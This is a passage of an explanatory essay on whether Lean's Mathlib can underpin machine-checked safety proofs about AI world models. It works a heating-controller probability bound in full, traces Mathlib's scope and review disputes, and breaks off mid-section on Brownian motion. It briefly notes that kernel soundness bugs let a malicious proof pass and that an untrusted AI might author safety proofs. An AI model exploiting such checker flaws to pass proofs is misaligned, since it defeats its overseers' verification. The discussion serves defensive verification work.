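# Whether pure-mathematics libraries can underpin safety proofs about world models

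## What does a safety proof about a world model need from a library?

A safety proof about a world model is a mathematical argument that a system, such as an AI agent or an automatic controller, will stay within agreed limits if a formal description of its surroundings (the world model) is accurate. Some AI safety researchers want developers of powerful AI systems to supply such proofs before deployment, written so that a computer can check every step. These proofs draw on large libraries of definitions and theorems that other people have already written as code. One of the largest is Mathlib, the general mathematics library for the proof assistant Lean. Research mathematicians wrote most of it, largely for their own purposes. People disagree about whether a library built for those purposes can support proofs about heating systems, power grids or AI agents, and about what should replace it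 if it cannot.

### Proof assistants, Lean and Mathlib

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions and proofs as code and checking the proofs mechanically. Examples include Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. Trust in a checked proof depends mainly on the kernel, a comparatively small program that tests each step against the rules of the underlying logic. The rest of the software, including the automation that helps users find proofs, can be large and fallible. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a paper on verifying a cryptographic proof system, explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

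In Lean a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of the type "natural number". Checking a proof then amounts to checking that an object has the type its author claims. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, introduce the idea to control engineers through short examples. One concerns the system x(k+1) = a·x(k), in which each step multiplies the state by a fixed number a. If |a| ≤ 1, a state that starts between −r and r stays there for ever, which makes that interval an invariant set, about the simplest safety guarantee there is. The Lean proof establishes a single step,

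|a·x| = |a|·|x| ≤ 1·|x| = |x| ≤ r,

and extends it to all k by induction. The last link is the hypothesis about x. Each of the others cites a lemma that Mathlib already contains: one for the absolute value of a product, one for multiplying an inequality by a nonnegative number, one for multiplication by 1. The code runs to about two dozen lines, because Mejari and colleagues did not have to construct the real numbers or prove anything about absolute values.

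Libraries exist so that people don't have to build formal proofs from scratch. On the Lean website, Lean's developers call doing so impractical, and they compare Mathlib with the standard libraries that spare programmers from rewriting basic data structures. Mathlib dates from 2017, when participants at the Big Proof conference in Cambridge decided to split most of the mathematics off from Lean's core. According to *What is the point of computers?* (2021), it then contained little beyond definitions of groups, rings, topological spaces and filters, and a construction of the rational numbers. Its maintainers, Johannes Hölzl and Mario Carneiro, had not yet added the real numbers. Each successful project attracted more mathematicians, who started further projects and contributed material back to Mathlib.

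*The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2019) described mathlib as "a community-driven effort to build a unified library of mathematics". By July 2026 it held 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems from 772 contributors, according to Mathlib's statistics page, as cited in *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026). In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), De Moura says he thinks mathematicians like Lean mostly because it lets them work with people they have never met. Lean's kernel makes that possible because it checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the stranger who wrote it.

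The kernel checks that a proof establishes its statement, but it can't check that a stranger's definitions make the statement mean what its author intended. If someone has defined integer multiplication wrongly, every theorem that uses the definition is about some other operation. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which reports on a large algebra collaboration, describes a correct proof of a flawed statement as mathematically meaningless.

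Formalization can also reveal flaws in statements that engineers have relied on for decades. Mejari and colleagues formalized a lemma from Lennart Ljung's 1999 textbook on system identification, which is the fitting of models to measured data. The lemma shows how to recover the noise that drove a system from the disturbance it produced. Ljung's proof swaps the order of an infinite double sum, a step that must be justified in Lean. The condition that justifies it holds for every possible run of the system if the noise is bounded. If the noise only has finite variance, which is the book's standing assumption, the condition holds with probability one, and Mejari and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that it holds for every run. The difference is harmless for most engineering purposes, but a proof that builds on the lemma may depend on which version is true.

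The kernel cannot be trusted completely either. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody reported a soundness bug, an error that lets the kernel accept a false theorem, in the entire release history of Lean 3, but two were fixed in Lean 4 in July 2026. Patrick Hulin, working with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, discovered the first that month, and Lean (2026) fixed it in a release of 22 July. Six days later, another release from Lean (2026) fixed a bug that Ramana Kumar had discovered. Either bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Only Kumar's bug affected the procedure that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The independent checker nanoda did not have Kumar's bug, but he showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a separate flaw in nanoda.

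An honest author is unlikely to run into errors of this sort by accident. But a safety proof may well come from an untrusted AI system, and anyone relying on such a proof should plan for a malicious author. The usual remedy is to run several independent checkers, and the Lean Kernel Arena now tests a range of them against both valid and invalid proofs.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives these tools their role in AI safety. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They object that testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. For systems that could do serious harm, Dalrymple and colleagues want a quantitative guarantee like those regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear plants, and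 they build it from three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. Without one, a proof can cover only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas people care about outcomes. By the authors' definition, the world model should include every potential future effect relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. The authors would like it to come from collective deliberation about risk. The verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In their example of an autonomous vehicle, the world model would cover other road users, the weather and the rest of the car, and the specification would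 be a "rulebook" with an order of priority among its rules.

Each component has several levels. World models start at level 0 (no model), progress through black-box simulators and causal models audited by human experts, and end with models formally proven to soundly abstract the laws of physics. Verifiers start with no guarantee, progress through various kinds of testing, and reach a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9 and a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They regard level 9 as enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. The AI system itself can remain a black box.

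The scheme depends on proofs being easier to check than to find, as Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) explain in *Provably safe systems*. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can be very hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical. A powerful, untrusted AI could therefore search for a proof, and a small, trusted program could check it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also make an economic argument: a developer has to repeat thorough testing for each new AI system, whereas specifications and verification methods can be reused at a much lower cost. A library can hold some of this reusable work. How much of it a given proof can use depends on what the proof needs, and the clearest way to find out is to write one down.

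### A heating controller, worked in full

Take a room with a thermostat, and let x(t) be the difference in degrees between the actual temperature and the set temperature at hour t. The controller removes a fifth of the deviation every hour, while open doors, sunshine and visitors add a random disturbance w(t):

x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + w(t).

The disturbances are independent, with mean 0 and variance 0.01, so their typical size is a tenth of a degree. The equation and these assumptions make up the world model. The specification requires that a room starting at the set temperature, x(0) = 0, has at most a 1% chance of being 5 degrees or more from that temperature at any time in the next 24 hours.

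The room has infinitely many possible temperature histories, so a proof can't follow them one by one. Control theorists instead use a certificate, a mathematical object whose properties, once checked, imply that the system meets its specification. Certificates for stability and invariance date from the mid-twentieth century, and engineers at first had to find them largely by hand, according to *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025). The certificate for this room is the squared deviation, V(x) = x². It is never negative, it is at least 25 whenever the deviation is 5 degrees or more, and it can grow only slowly on average.

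To see how slowly, square the equation:

V(x(t+1)) = 0.64·x(t)² + 1.6·x(t)·w(t) + w(t)².

Now take the expected value given everything that has happened up to hour t. Relative to that history x(t) is a constant, and w(t) is independent of it with mean 0, so the middle term vanishes. The last term averages 0.01, the variance. Hence

E[V(x(t+1)) | history] = 0.64·x(t)² + 0.01 ≤ V(x(t)) + 0.01.

The next step uses a supermartingale. This is a random sequence M(0), M(1), M(2) and so on whose expected next value, given the history, never exceeds its present value. (The definition also requires that M(t) depend only on the history up to t and have a finite expectation, and both conditions hold here.) A gambler's fortune at a casino is the standard example. V is not quite a supermartingale, because in a room exactly at its set temperature V is 0 and its expected next value is 0.01. Adding an allowance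 for the hours that remain repairs this. Define, for t from 0 to 24,

M(t) = V(x(t)) + 0.01·(24 − t).

Each hour, V rises by at most 0.01 on average and the allowance falls by exactly 0.01, so E[M(t+1) | history] ≤ M(t). M is also never negative during the 24 hours.

For nonnegative supermartingales there is a classical maximal inequality, often under the name of Jean Ville: the probability that M ever reaches a level λ is at most the expected value of M(0) divided by λ. The idea of the proof is to stop the sequence the moment it reaches λ. Stopping cannot raise the expectation above its starting value, and the stopped sequence is worth at least λ in every case that reached the level. In the heated room M(0) = 0 + 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. Whenever the deviation reaches 5 degrees, V is at least 25 and so is M. Therefore

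P(|x(t)| ≥ 5 for some t ≤ 24) ≤ 24 × 0.01 / 25 = 0.0096,

or 0.96%, and the controller meets its specification. The maximal inequality does real work here. Someone who instead bounded the risk at each hour separately, using the variance of x(t), and added up the 24 results would arrive at about 2.5% and miss the target.

The same argument works for any system with a suitable V. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) calls a function a c-martingale if its expected value rises by at most a constant c per step. If V is a nonnegative c-martingale, the probability that it reaches λ within T steps is at most (V(x(0)) + cT)/λ, a result the paper traces to Harold Kushner's 1965 work. Substituting V(x(0)) = 0, c = 0.01, T = 24 and λ = 25 gives the 0.96%.

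The bound is loose for any disturbance a heating engineer would expect. If the noise is normally distributed, the standard deviation of x(t) never exceeds a sixth of a degree, so 5 degrees is at least thirty standard deviations away and the true probability is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰. If the noise takes only the values +0.1 and −0.1, the deviation never exceeds half a degree, so the probability is zero.

But suppose the disturbance each hour is a jump of 5 degrees up or down with probability 0.0004, and zero otherwise. Its mean is still 0 and its variance still 0.01, and the chance of trouble within the day is 1 − 0.9996²⁴, about 0.956%. A guarantee for this room noticeably better than 0.96% therefore requires knowing more about the disturbances than their mean and variance.

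The bounds are loose in larger examples too. Jagtap and colleagues modelled a building of ten rooms and asked for the chance that rooms starting in a cool band would all reach a warm band, or the reverse. Their certificates put this chance at no more than 1.8%, while 50,000 simulated runs put it between 0.03% and 0.16%. Such bounds are loose partly because of the conditions a certificate must meet. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) shows that the usual conditions are stricter than necessary in states that are already unsafe, and offers strictly less conservative ones.

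### What the proof used

The heating argument takes half a page on paper, but a version for a proof assistant requires much more detail. Its statement needs a probability space, disturbances that are measurable functions on that space, hypotheses for their independence, mean and variance, and a recursive definition of x(t). The phrase "given the history" becomes a filtration, which is a growing sequence of collections of events, one for each hour, representing the information available by then. The proof must show that x(t) depends only on that information, that x(t)² has a finite expectation, and that a factor determined by the history can be moved outside a conditional expectation. The existence of conditional expectations is itself a substantial theorem of measure theory. Textbooks omit most of this, and an engineer with a library can omit nearly as much, but only if the library already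 contains each fact in a usable form.

The ingredients fall into five layers.

| Layer | What the heating proof took from it |
| --- | --- |
| General mathematics | Real numbers and inequalities, measure, independence, conditional expectation, the maximal inequality for nonnegative supermartingales |
| Certificate rule | If V is nonnegative, rises by at most c per step on average and is at least λ in every harmful state, the chance of harm within T steps is at most (V(x(0)) + cT)/λ |
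| Domain definitions | Temperature deviation, degrees and hours, the controller, the 5-degree limit |
| Numerical computation | 0.8² = 0.64 and 24 × 0.01 / 25 = 0.0096; in larger problems, the search for V |
| Empirical claim | The temperature in this building follows the equation, with disturbances of that mean and variance |

The general mathematics layer contains what a research mathematician would recognise as mathematics. It includes probability, which Lean's developers list as part of Mathlib. The certificate rule follows from probability theory in a few lines. Few probabilists would think the rule worth naming as a theorem, but every engineer who uses certificates needs it, preferably in the same form each time.

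Domain definitions look trivial in the example because x(t) is a bare real number, but this also means that a mistake in units could go undetected. If someone had measured the disturbances in degrees Celsius and written the 5-degree limit in Fahrenheit, the kernel would still have accepted the proof. A library with a type for temperatures could prevent that comparison.

The numerical layer is just arithmetic for one room. For ten rooms, Jagtap and colleagues used optimization software to search for two quadratic certificates, each with 255 unknown coefficients, which took a total of 18 minutes. Nobody has to trust the software if a proof assistant confirms, in exact arithmetic and accounting for rounding, that the function it returned has the properties the rule requires. No checker can verify the empirical claim, and the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk FAR.AI published,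 objects that the scheme only moves the safety problem into that claim.

The dispute over libraries concerns the upper three layers: general mathematics, the certificate rule and the domain definitions. People disagree mainly about who will write and maintain the definitions needed, and where, rather than about whether the mathematics can express them. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that standard set theory can encode all of mainstream mathematics, physics, engineering and economics, and Lean is comparably expressive. But before an engineer can use a definition, someone has to write it in Lean and make it fit the definitions around it, and someone then has to keep it working as the library changes.

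Remarks by different people combine into the position that Mathlib's contributors follow the interests and standards of research mathematics and will therefore not supply applied foundations. Oliver Nash explained in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2021) that he works on Mathlib "because it's there", which is evidence of such a motive, though he was not arguing for the position.

Another view is that purpose-built languages and libraries should supply the foundations. In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Nora Ammann calls for a common substrate in which engineers and AI agents can express and combine application-specific modelling languages, with certificates stored alongside the models they concern.

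The remaining position is that general libraries will grow to cover the need. Steve Omohundro, who wrote the 2024 paper with Ammann and others, suggested this in a comment under the LessWrong post *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*. He said that several sciences were already putting their basic models into Lean and that Mathlib was beginning to include probability theory. Lean's developers go further on a page meant to win over organisations interested in AI safety verification, telling them that Mathlib "likely has the mathematical foundations you need".

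## How does Mathlib decide what to include?

Nobody plans Mathlib's contents. When Mushtak (2024) asked in *How do you decide what to add to mathlib?* which theorems a newcomer should add first, Yury Kudryashov replied that contributors formalize whatever they like, generally because they need it for a larger goal. The maintainers then decide whether the code is in good shape and whether the subject is in scope. An engineer who wants Mathlib to cover a new field must therefore write the material, or find someone who will, and then persuade the maintainers to accept it.

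### The written policy

The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* is the nearest thing to a rulebook. Maintainers almost always welcome a single lemma that fits into an existing theory, and usually a longer extension as well. Completely new theories are harder, and the community asks anyone proposing one to consider two questions:

- Do mathematics departments typically teach or study the material, whether in an undergraduate or graduate course or in a research seminar?
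- Does the topic fall within the mathematical interests of the maintainers?

If the answer to the first is no, the material may be out of scope. If the answer to the second is no, the code may be hard to maintain as Lean and Mathlib change. The community admits it has no formal description of Mathlib's remit, but it tells contributors not to think of the library as "all of mathematics and related areas". It expects the maintainers to face some hard decisions as proposals accumulate.

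Contributors whose topic doesn't fit can start their own separate repository that imports Mathlib. The community especially recommends this for fields outside the maintainers' expertise and for people who want to move quickly.

The heating controller illustrates how these questions might apply. Probability courses in mathematics departments cover conditional expectation and the maximal inequality for supermartingales, so both should be in scope. The certificate rule comes from control engineering, but someone could submit it as a lemma about supermartingales, and maintainers tend to accept small additions of that kind. A type for room temperatures would fail the first question. A general theory of controllers is harder to judge, because some mathematics departments teach control theory and others leave it to engineers.

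### The promise to maintain

Once the maintainers accept code, they promise to maintain it indefinitely, as the Lean community's *Mathlib's values* explains. If a new version of Lean or a change elsewhere in the library breaks a proof, they are responsible for getting it repaired, even if its author has left the project.

Keeping Mathlib working as Lean changes can take a lot of work. Lean's developers release a new version every month, and Lean 4 was not compatible with Lean 3 at all. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that volunteers spent ten months converting about a million lines of Mathlib, at roughly a dozen files a day. A program translated what it could. Where a faithful translation was impossible, people left notes describing the problem and their workaround, and by the summer of 2023 there were well over 5,000 of these notes. Three people dealt with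 more than two thirds of them in early 2025, but about 1,500 remained that August. A theory that no maintainer understood would be among the hardest to update after a change like that, which is a practical reason for the second question.

The promise also makes maintainers demanding about code that already works. In Lean, "sorry" is a placeholder for a missing proof, and the community's slogan is that zero sorrys is "a starting point, not an end point". Reviewers check that definitions mean what a mathematician would expect, which the kernel can't do. They ask for hypotheses as weak as is reasonable, small lemmas that make each new definition usable, and code that compiles quickly and is unlikely to break. They also favour general definitions over more specialised ones, and classical logic over constructive logic. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MathlibPR*, collected 3,687 accepted pull requests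 whose authors had to revise a version that already compiled.

### From pull request to library

A contributor copies Mathlib, changes the copy and opens a pull request, preferably a small one. Automated tests compile the result and reject any "sorry". If the tests pass and nothing else is blocking the request, it joins a public queue. Anyone may review it, and the author answers comments and revises, often more than once. Members of a group of experienced reviewers can then recommend it to the maintainers. Only a maintainer can give final approval, after which a program merges the change.

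Baanen and colleagues compare the reviewers to a journal's referees and the maintainers to its editors. But maintainers merge most accepted requests without a reviewer's recommendation. *Scaling mathlib* (Rothgang, January 2025) reports that reviewers had recommended 1,659 of 4,986 merged requests, about a third, although other people may have commented on the rest. Most maintainers do this work alongside teaching, administration or supervision.

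Baanen and colleagues put the number of maintainers at around 30 in August 2025 and wrote that it was growing steadily. Rothgang's counts show no growth, with 28 maintainers in January 2025 and 28 again in *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang 2026), slides for an August 2026 workshop, which also list 32 further reviewers. New maintainers may have joined as others left.

Open requests numbered about 1,500 in August 2025, according to Baanen and colleagues, and just under 2,000 in September, according to the Lean community. Both are round numbers, so the true rise may have been smaller. Most open requests aren't waiting for a reviewer. Some are unfinished, some depend on other requests, and some are waiting for their authors. Xie and colleagues cite a 2026 roadmap in which the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports the library, put the review backlog at roughly 300 requests and the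 median wait at around two weeks. The Initiative nevertheless identified the review queue as the main constraint on Mathlib's growth.

The median wait is two weeks, but some requests wait much longer. Baanen and colleagues reproduce part of a list of stale requests from the summer of 2025. One of them added free monads, which computer scientists use to represent programs with side effects. It had two approvals and had spent 66 days in review. Long waits were not limited to computer science, since a reorganisation of some topology files had spent 75 days in review.

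### How the people who run Mathlib explain its scope

Paulino (2022), in *scope of mathlib*, asked whether any academic mathematics was off limits. Johan Commelin, one of the maintainers, thought 99% of it should be in scope in theory. His exceptions were mathematics that had gone out of fashion, conjectures too imprecise to formalize, and alternative logical foundations. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gave a narrower answer, saying Mathlib was concentrating on what mathematics departments were doing in 2022 because that was what mattered to mathematicians then.

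By January 2025, participants in the discussion that Mushtak had started had proposed several incompatible tests for inclusion. Kim Morrison, also a maintainer, strongly encouraged people to develop material elsewhere unless someone in a neighbouring field, or preferably a distant one, would use it. Patrick Massot called Mathlib's wide scope a historical accident and expected it to shrink as more people took up Lean. Buzzard asked whether lectures or seminars in the world's top mathematics departments covered the topic. Joseph Myers, who described himself as a maximalist, wanted to include anything likely to be reused, if necessary spread over several closely integrated repositories. A certificate rule that every verification engineer relies on would easily pass Myers's test but could fail Buzzard's.

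Chou (2025) had heard a claim that Mathlib's material on computability, the theory of what machines can compute, would move to CSLib, a separate computer science library for Lean. In *Is there a plan to offload Mathlib.Computability to Cslib?*, Chou asked for a clear policy. Buzzard replied that several attempts to settle Mathlib's scope officially had failed, essentially because it is hard to get 30 people to agree. Ruben Van de Velde said that in practice the main limit was the availability of maintainers to review incoming work.

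According to Yaël Dillies, Mathlib's founders built it partly in reaction to how well other languages and libraries had long served theoretical computer science. This left Mathlib short of people able to review computer science, so Dillies thought it reasonable to move some computability theory to a library with better-suited maintainers. If that history is right, the shortage stems from whom Mathlib set out to attract. Chou asked why Mathlib couldn't recruit CSLib's reviewers instead. Buzzard answered that maintainers couldn't produce reviewers on demand, and that 2,000 requests were already open.

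Mario Carneiro, the early maintainer, said there was no plan to move the files and that he would probably oppose one, because CSLib's future was uncertain and the move would hand the files to a different organisation with different maintainers. In December he added that material already in Mathlib was in scope, and that being more computer science than mathematics was not reason enough to remove it. He considered all of theoretical computer science in scope, but acknowledged that other maintainers disagreed.

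### Combinatorial games

The Lean community uses combinatorial game theory as its example of a project that belongs outside Mathlib. *Combinatorial games in Lean*, an entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir, defines a combinatorial game as a two-player game that has no hidden information and must end, and in which whoever cannot move loses. Nim fits this definition, but poker doesn't because players hide their cards. The theory has little to do with the game theory economists study. It is pure mathematics and gives rise to the surreal numbers, a number system built out of games.

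Mathlib contained the basics of the theory, but contributors wanted to rebuild them because the existing definition treated some games as different when they should have been equal. Repairing this meant changing thousands of lines, and Violeta Hernández later explained that very few maintainers had the knowledge or time to review a change of that size. Contributors had already begun splitting up two enormous pull requests from about two years earlier.

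In January 2025, Hernández (2025) agreed with Morrison in *Repository for combinatorial games* that particular games, such as domineering, could live outside Mathlib, but wanted the general theory to stay. In February, Massot proposed moving the folders for games and surreal numbers too, unless another part of Mathlib used them. He suggested looking for files whose authors had repeatedly had to chase the maintainers because no maintainer was interested. Hernández replied that this described the entire game folder. Massot didn't think this was a misfortune, since the authors would no longer have to beg for reviews in a new repository.

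Buzzard hesitated to become a maintainer of a repository whose material he barely knew. Massot told him it would be much like Mathlib, where no single maintainer understands everything, and that he could ignore games just as he ignored probability, which Massot chose as an example because neither of them knew much about it. Probability stayed in Mathlib anyway, so a subject needs somebody's interest but not every maintainer's.

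The new repository was running by 25 February. Two weeks later, Hernández (2025) announced it in *Combinatorial game theory repository*, with the rebuilt definition in place. Hernández also mentioned related requests to Mathlib that had stalled for months. By August the contributors had defined division for surreal numbers and written a tool that automatically compares many small games. Hernández then asked to mark Mathlib's old versions as obsolete.

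Buzzard thought part of the trouble was that Mathlib had no clear vision. He recalled that the aim was at first to do mathematics and grow, and then to cover an undergraduate curriculum. After that, the library grew in whatever direction its active contributors took it. Michael Rothgang, who was not a maintainer, understood the split to be practical and said he wouldn't be surprised if the material returned once other mathematics in Mathlib needed it.

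### Valued constraint satisfaction

Valued constraint satisfaction problems are closer to engineering than combinatorial games, which are among the purest topics in mathematics. Suppose a network operator must give each of several radio masts one of three frequencies, and incurs a penalty whenever two neighbouring masts share a frequency. The operator wants the assignment with the lowest total penalty. In general, such a problem has variables, a set of values they can take, and cost functions that each depend on a few of the variables. The task is to minimise the sum of the costs. Many problems in discrete optimization have this form.

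Martin Dvořák began contributing the theory to Mathlib in 2023. In January 2025, after reading Morrison's test, he asked whether Mathlib would now reject the theory as out of scope, even if reviewers were available. Buzzard said he didn't think he had come across the subject in the departments where he had worked, so he wouldn't argue for it. But he said he was speaking only for himself and would stay silent if the question came up.

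So nobody gave Dvořák a ruling either way. The basic definitions are in Mathlib, in a folder for combinatorial optimization. The theorems built on them are in Dvořák's own repository, which he describes in Reservoir's *General-Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* as a playground for experiments before they go to Mathlib. One theorem shows that a standard linear relaxation of these problems is valid. Relaxation, a common technique in engineering, replaces a hard problem with an easier one whose solution gives a bound on the original. In *VCSP project discussion* (Dvořák, 2024), the first question from a reader was whether integer programming, which is also widely used in applied optimization, was planned. Dvořák replied that it was available as a special case, but with no theory or algorithms yet, and that he would welcome contributions.

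Buzzard's silence would not have blocked the theorems, and other maintainers might well have accepted them. But someone still has to approve a new theory and agree to maintain it, so a subject can stay out of Mathlib even if nobody objects to it.

### Principle, taste or capacity?

Material could stay out of Mathlib because a rule excludes it, because the maintainers don't care for it, or because they lack the time or knowledge to review it. A competent reviewer should be able to solve the last problem, but a rule would apply no matter who offered to help.

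Mathlib appears to have no firm rule. Its maintainers have failed to agree on one, and the written policy is mostly questions. Its decisions don't follow a divide between pure and applied mathematics either, since it removed combinatorial games but kept the definitions for constraint satisfaction. Tanner Duve got some basic results on Turing degrees, which classify unsolvable problems, into Mathlib, but he said they took a while to merge because computability wasn't among the maintainers' listed interests.

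Reviewer capacity explains most of this, and the size of the proposed change to the game definitions is the clearest example. But capacity is hard to separate from taste when the reviewers are mostly volunteers or have other jobs, because people learn the mathematics they like and review what they know. Looking for files that no maintainer wanted to review, as Massot suggests, would therefore turn up subjects maintainers find boring as well as ones they don't know.

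The case of labelled transition systems does not fit so well. A labelled transition system is a set of states with labelled steps between them. Computer scientists use these systems to model programs and machines, and a simple world model can take the same form. Fabrizio Montesi proposed adding them to Mathlib. When people pointed out that Mathlib had no good reviewers for the subject, he offered to review it himself. By his account in *cslib* (Montesi, 2025), there was no interest and the topic was deemed out of scope, and he then started the library that became CSLib. His offer of expertise was not enough, which suggests that taste or an unwritten principle played a part.

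In the discussion that Chou had opened, Carneiro told Montesi that transition systems would belong in Mathlib if something else there needed them. Buzzard made a similar case for automata, the simple abstract machines that Montesi had built on top of transition systems. He wanted at least the basic definitions in Mathlib because mathematicians prove theorems about automatic groups, which are defined using automata. Both arguments could justify including an applied idea, but only as far as other mathematics in the library required it.

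Even so, Montesi's offer would not have fully solved the capacity problem, because a reviewer can recommend code but the maintainers must approve it and keep it working. Morrison explained that adding maintainers is slow because each new one also joins the team's decision-making, which runs on consensus and falls back on votes. Morrison therefore preferred to move areas with few reviewers, including computability, into active downstream libraries. Carneiro wanted smaller teams within Mathlib, each responsible for its own subject, and thought the number of maintainers could then grow fivefold. He regarded separate libraries as a backup for when reviewers didn't appear in time. "The point is that we need people, not definitions and proofs," he wrote. Under Carneiro's plan, control theorists who wanted their subject in Mathlib could review related requests for a while and then become its maintainers,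 while under Morrison's they would probably do better to run their own library.

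## Is Mathlib growing towards applied mathematics?

Carneiro's plan works only if enough people want to do applied work. The argument that they won't, pieced together from several people's remarks, runs as follows:

1. Most of the people who write Mathlib are volunteers, or academics with other duties.
2. They formalize what interests them or what earns them credit in their field.
3. The groundwork for applied proofs, such as a standard certificate rule, interests few research mathematicians and earns them little credit.
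4. So the groundwork stays unbuilt.

Reasonable evidence supports the first two premises. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026), only a handful of people maintain the library full time, and both Kudryashov and Nash described contributors as following their own interests. The credit people get for applied groundwork is harder to document. Formalizing a proof usually takes months, and some of the mathematicians Quanta Magazine interviewed thought even pure mathematicians could spend that time better. One of them, Aravind Asok, suggested that mathematicians should write less but said current incentives discourage it. Someone who spends those months formalizing a rule that probabilists find obvious presumably gets even less credit.

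Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if no employer pays for the groundwork and nobody produces it as part of a more interesting project.

Steve Omohundro was more hopeful in his 2024 comment on LessWrong. He cited a group formalizing chemical physics as an example of scientists putting their models into Lean, and he listed physics and probability theory among the subjects that Mathlib was beginning to include. The example supports his claim about Lean better than his claim about Mathlib, since people can write chemical physics in Lean without adding any of it to Mathlib.

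Lean's developers tell organisations interested in AI safety verification that Mathlib probably has the mathematics they need. They have an interest in saying so, because they want those organisations to adopt Lean. But on the same page they advise readers to check Mathlib's documentation to see whether it covers their field, which is a fair way to test the claim.

### Size and subjects

Mathlib grew from roughly a million lines when it moved to Lean 4 in 2023 to 1.9 million when Baanen and colleagues described it in August 2025. Quanta Magazine reported more than 260,000 theorems in March 2026, and by July there were almost 282,000. The March figure is rounded, but growth over those four months was probably no more than about 8%.

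Two older libraries are still larger than Mathlib. Baanen and colleagues put the Mizar Mathematical Library at 3.7 million lines and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs at 4.8 million. About half of the articles in Isabelle's archive analyse or verify particular algorithms. Isabelle is also an academic project, so academics will evidently write many applied proofs under some conditions. Many Isabelle contributors are computer scientists, who can publish a verified algorithm as research in their own field. The incentive argument therefore applies mainly to research mathematicians, and it would be much weaker for a library that attracted other contributors.

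The Lean community provides labels for people moving work into Mathlib from large separate projects. These labels give one indication of which subjects are growing, which Mathlib's total size does not show. Three of the seven projects concern number theory or algebraic geometry (Fermat's Last Theorem, class field theory and toric varieties). The others concern higher category theory, sphere packing, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and Brownian motion. Only Brownian motion is a standard modelling tool in science and engineering. The labels miss small contributions, which may be spread differently across subjects.

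Quanta Magazine reports a similar imbalance within pure mathematics. Lean and the definitions chosen for its library suit number theory and algebraic geometry well, but are less suited to graph theory, which anyone modelling a power grid or a computer network would want.

### The heating proof against the documentation

Mathlib has the conditional expectations and filtrations used in the heating proof, since its martingale theory is built from them. The maximal inequality that the proof also needs takes a little more work.

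Mathlib's *Optional stopping theorem (fair game theorem)* covers submartingales, random sequences whose expected next value is never below the present one. It also contains Doob's maximal inequality for nonnegative submartingales, which uses the value at the end of the period to bound the chance of reaching a given level. The heating proof instead needs a bound based on the starting value of a supermartingale M.

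An engineer can derive that bound by stopping M when it reaches the level, as before. The derivation needs the optional stopping theorem to show that stopping cannot raise the expected value of M, and the theorem applies because −M is a submartingale.

This is a short exercise for someone who knows both martingales and Lean, but it could take an engineer who knows neither a long time.

The proof also assumes that independent disturbances with the right mean and variance exist. If they could not, the theorem would be true but would apply to nothing. *Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2026) describes a result that rules this out for models that move in steps. The modeller supplies Markov kernels, which are rules giving the distribution of the next state, and the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem produces a probability measure on entire trajectories. For the heated room,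 the kernel takes a deviation x to the distribution of 0.8·x + w.

The table also covers subjects that a more realistic world model would need, as they stood in mid-2026.

| Ingredient | In Mathlib | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real numbers, measure, independence, conditional expectation | Present | The martingale theory relies on them |
| Filtrations and martingales in discrete time | Present | Includes optional stopping |
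| Maximal inequality for nonnegative supermartingales | Partial | Follows from optional stopping, as above |
| Existence of step-by-step random models | Present | Ionescu-Tulcea theorem |
| Continuous-time random processes | Partial | Brownian motion at finitely many times; much of the rest is in a separate project |
| Differential equations | Partial | Existence and uniqueness for ordinary equations; stochastic equations need an integral still under construction |
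| Optimization | Partial | Definitions for valued constraint satisfaction; Dvořák's main theorems are elsewhere |
| Control theory | Absent as a subject | Mathlib has the linear algebra and analysis it draws on |

The Lean developers' claim is close to true for the general mathematics behind the hourly model, but much less accurate for continuous time. Their list of Mathlib's subjects includes dynamics and linear algebra but not optimization or control.

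Even experts can't reliably tell which theorems a library contains from the subjects it covers. Rémy Degenne has worked on Mathlib's probability theory for years. In August 2025, while planning new work on random processes, he suggested that someone prove Doob's Lp inequality, a standard relative of the maximal inequality. "I thought we proved it years ago," he wrote in Degenne (2025), *Second phase of the project*, "but apparently not."

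### Brownian motion

A real room changes temperature continuously, so an engineer might prefer to replace the hourly equation with a stochastic differential equation:

dx = −0.2231·x dt + 0.1113 dB.

Here B is Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Its change over any period is independent of everything before that period and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance equal to the period's length. With these two constants, hourly readings follow the old equation, with normally distributed disturbances of variance 0.01.

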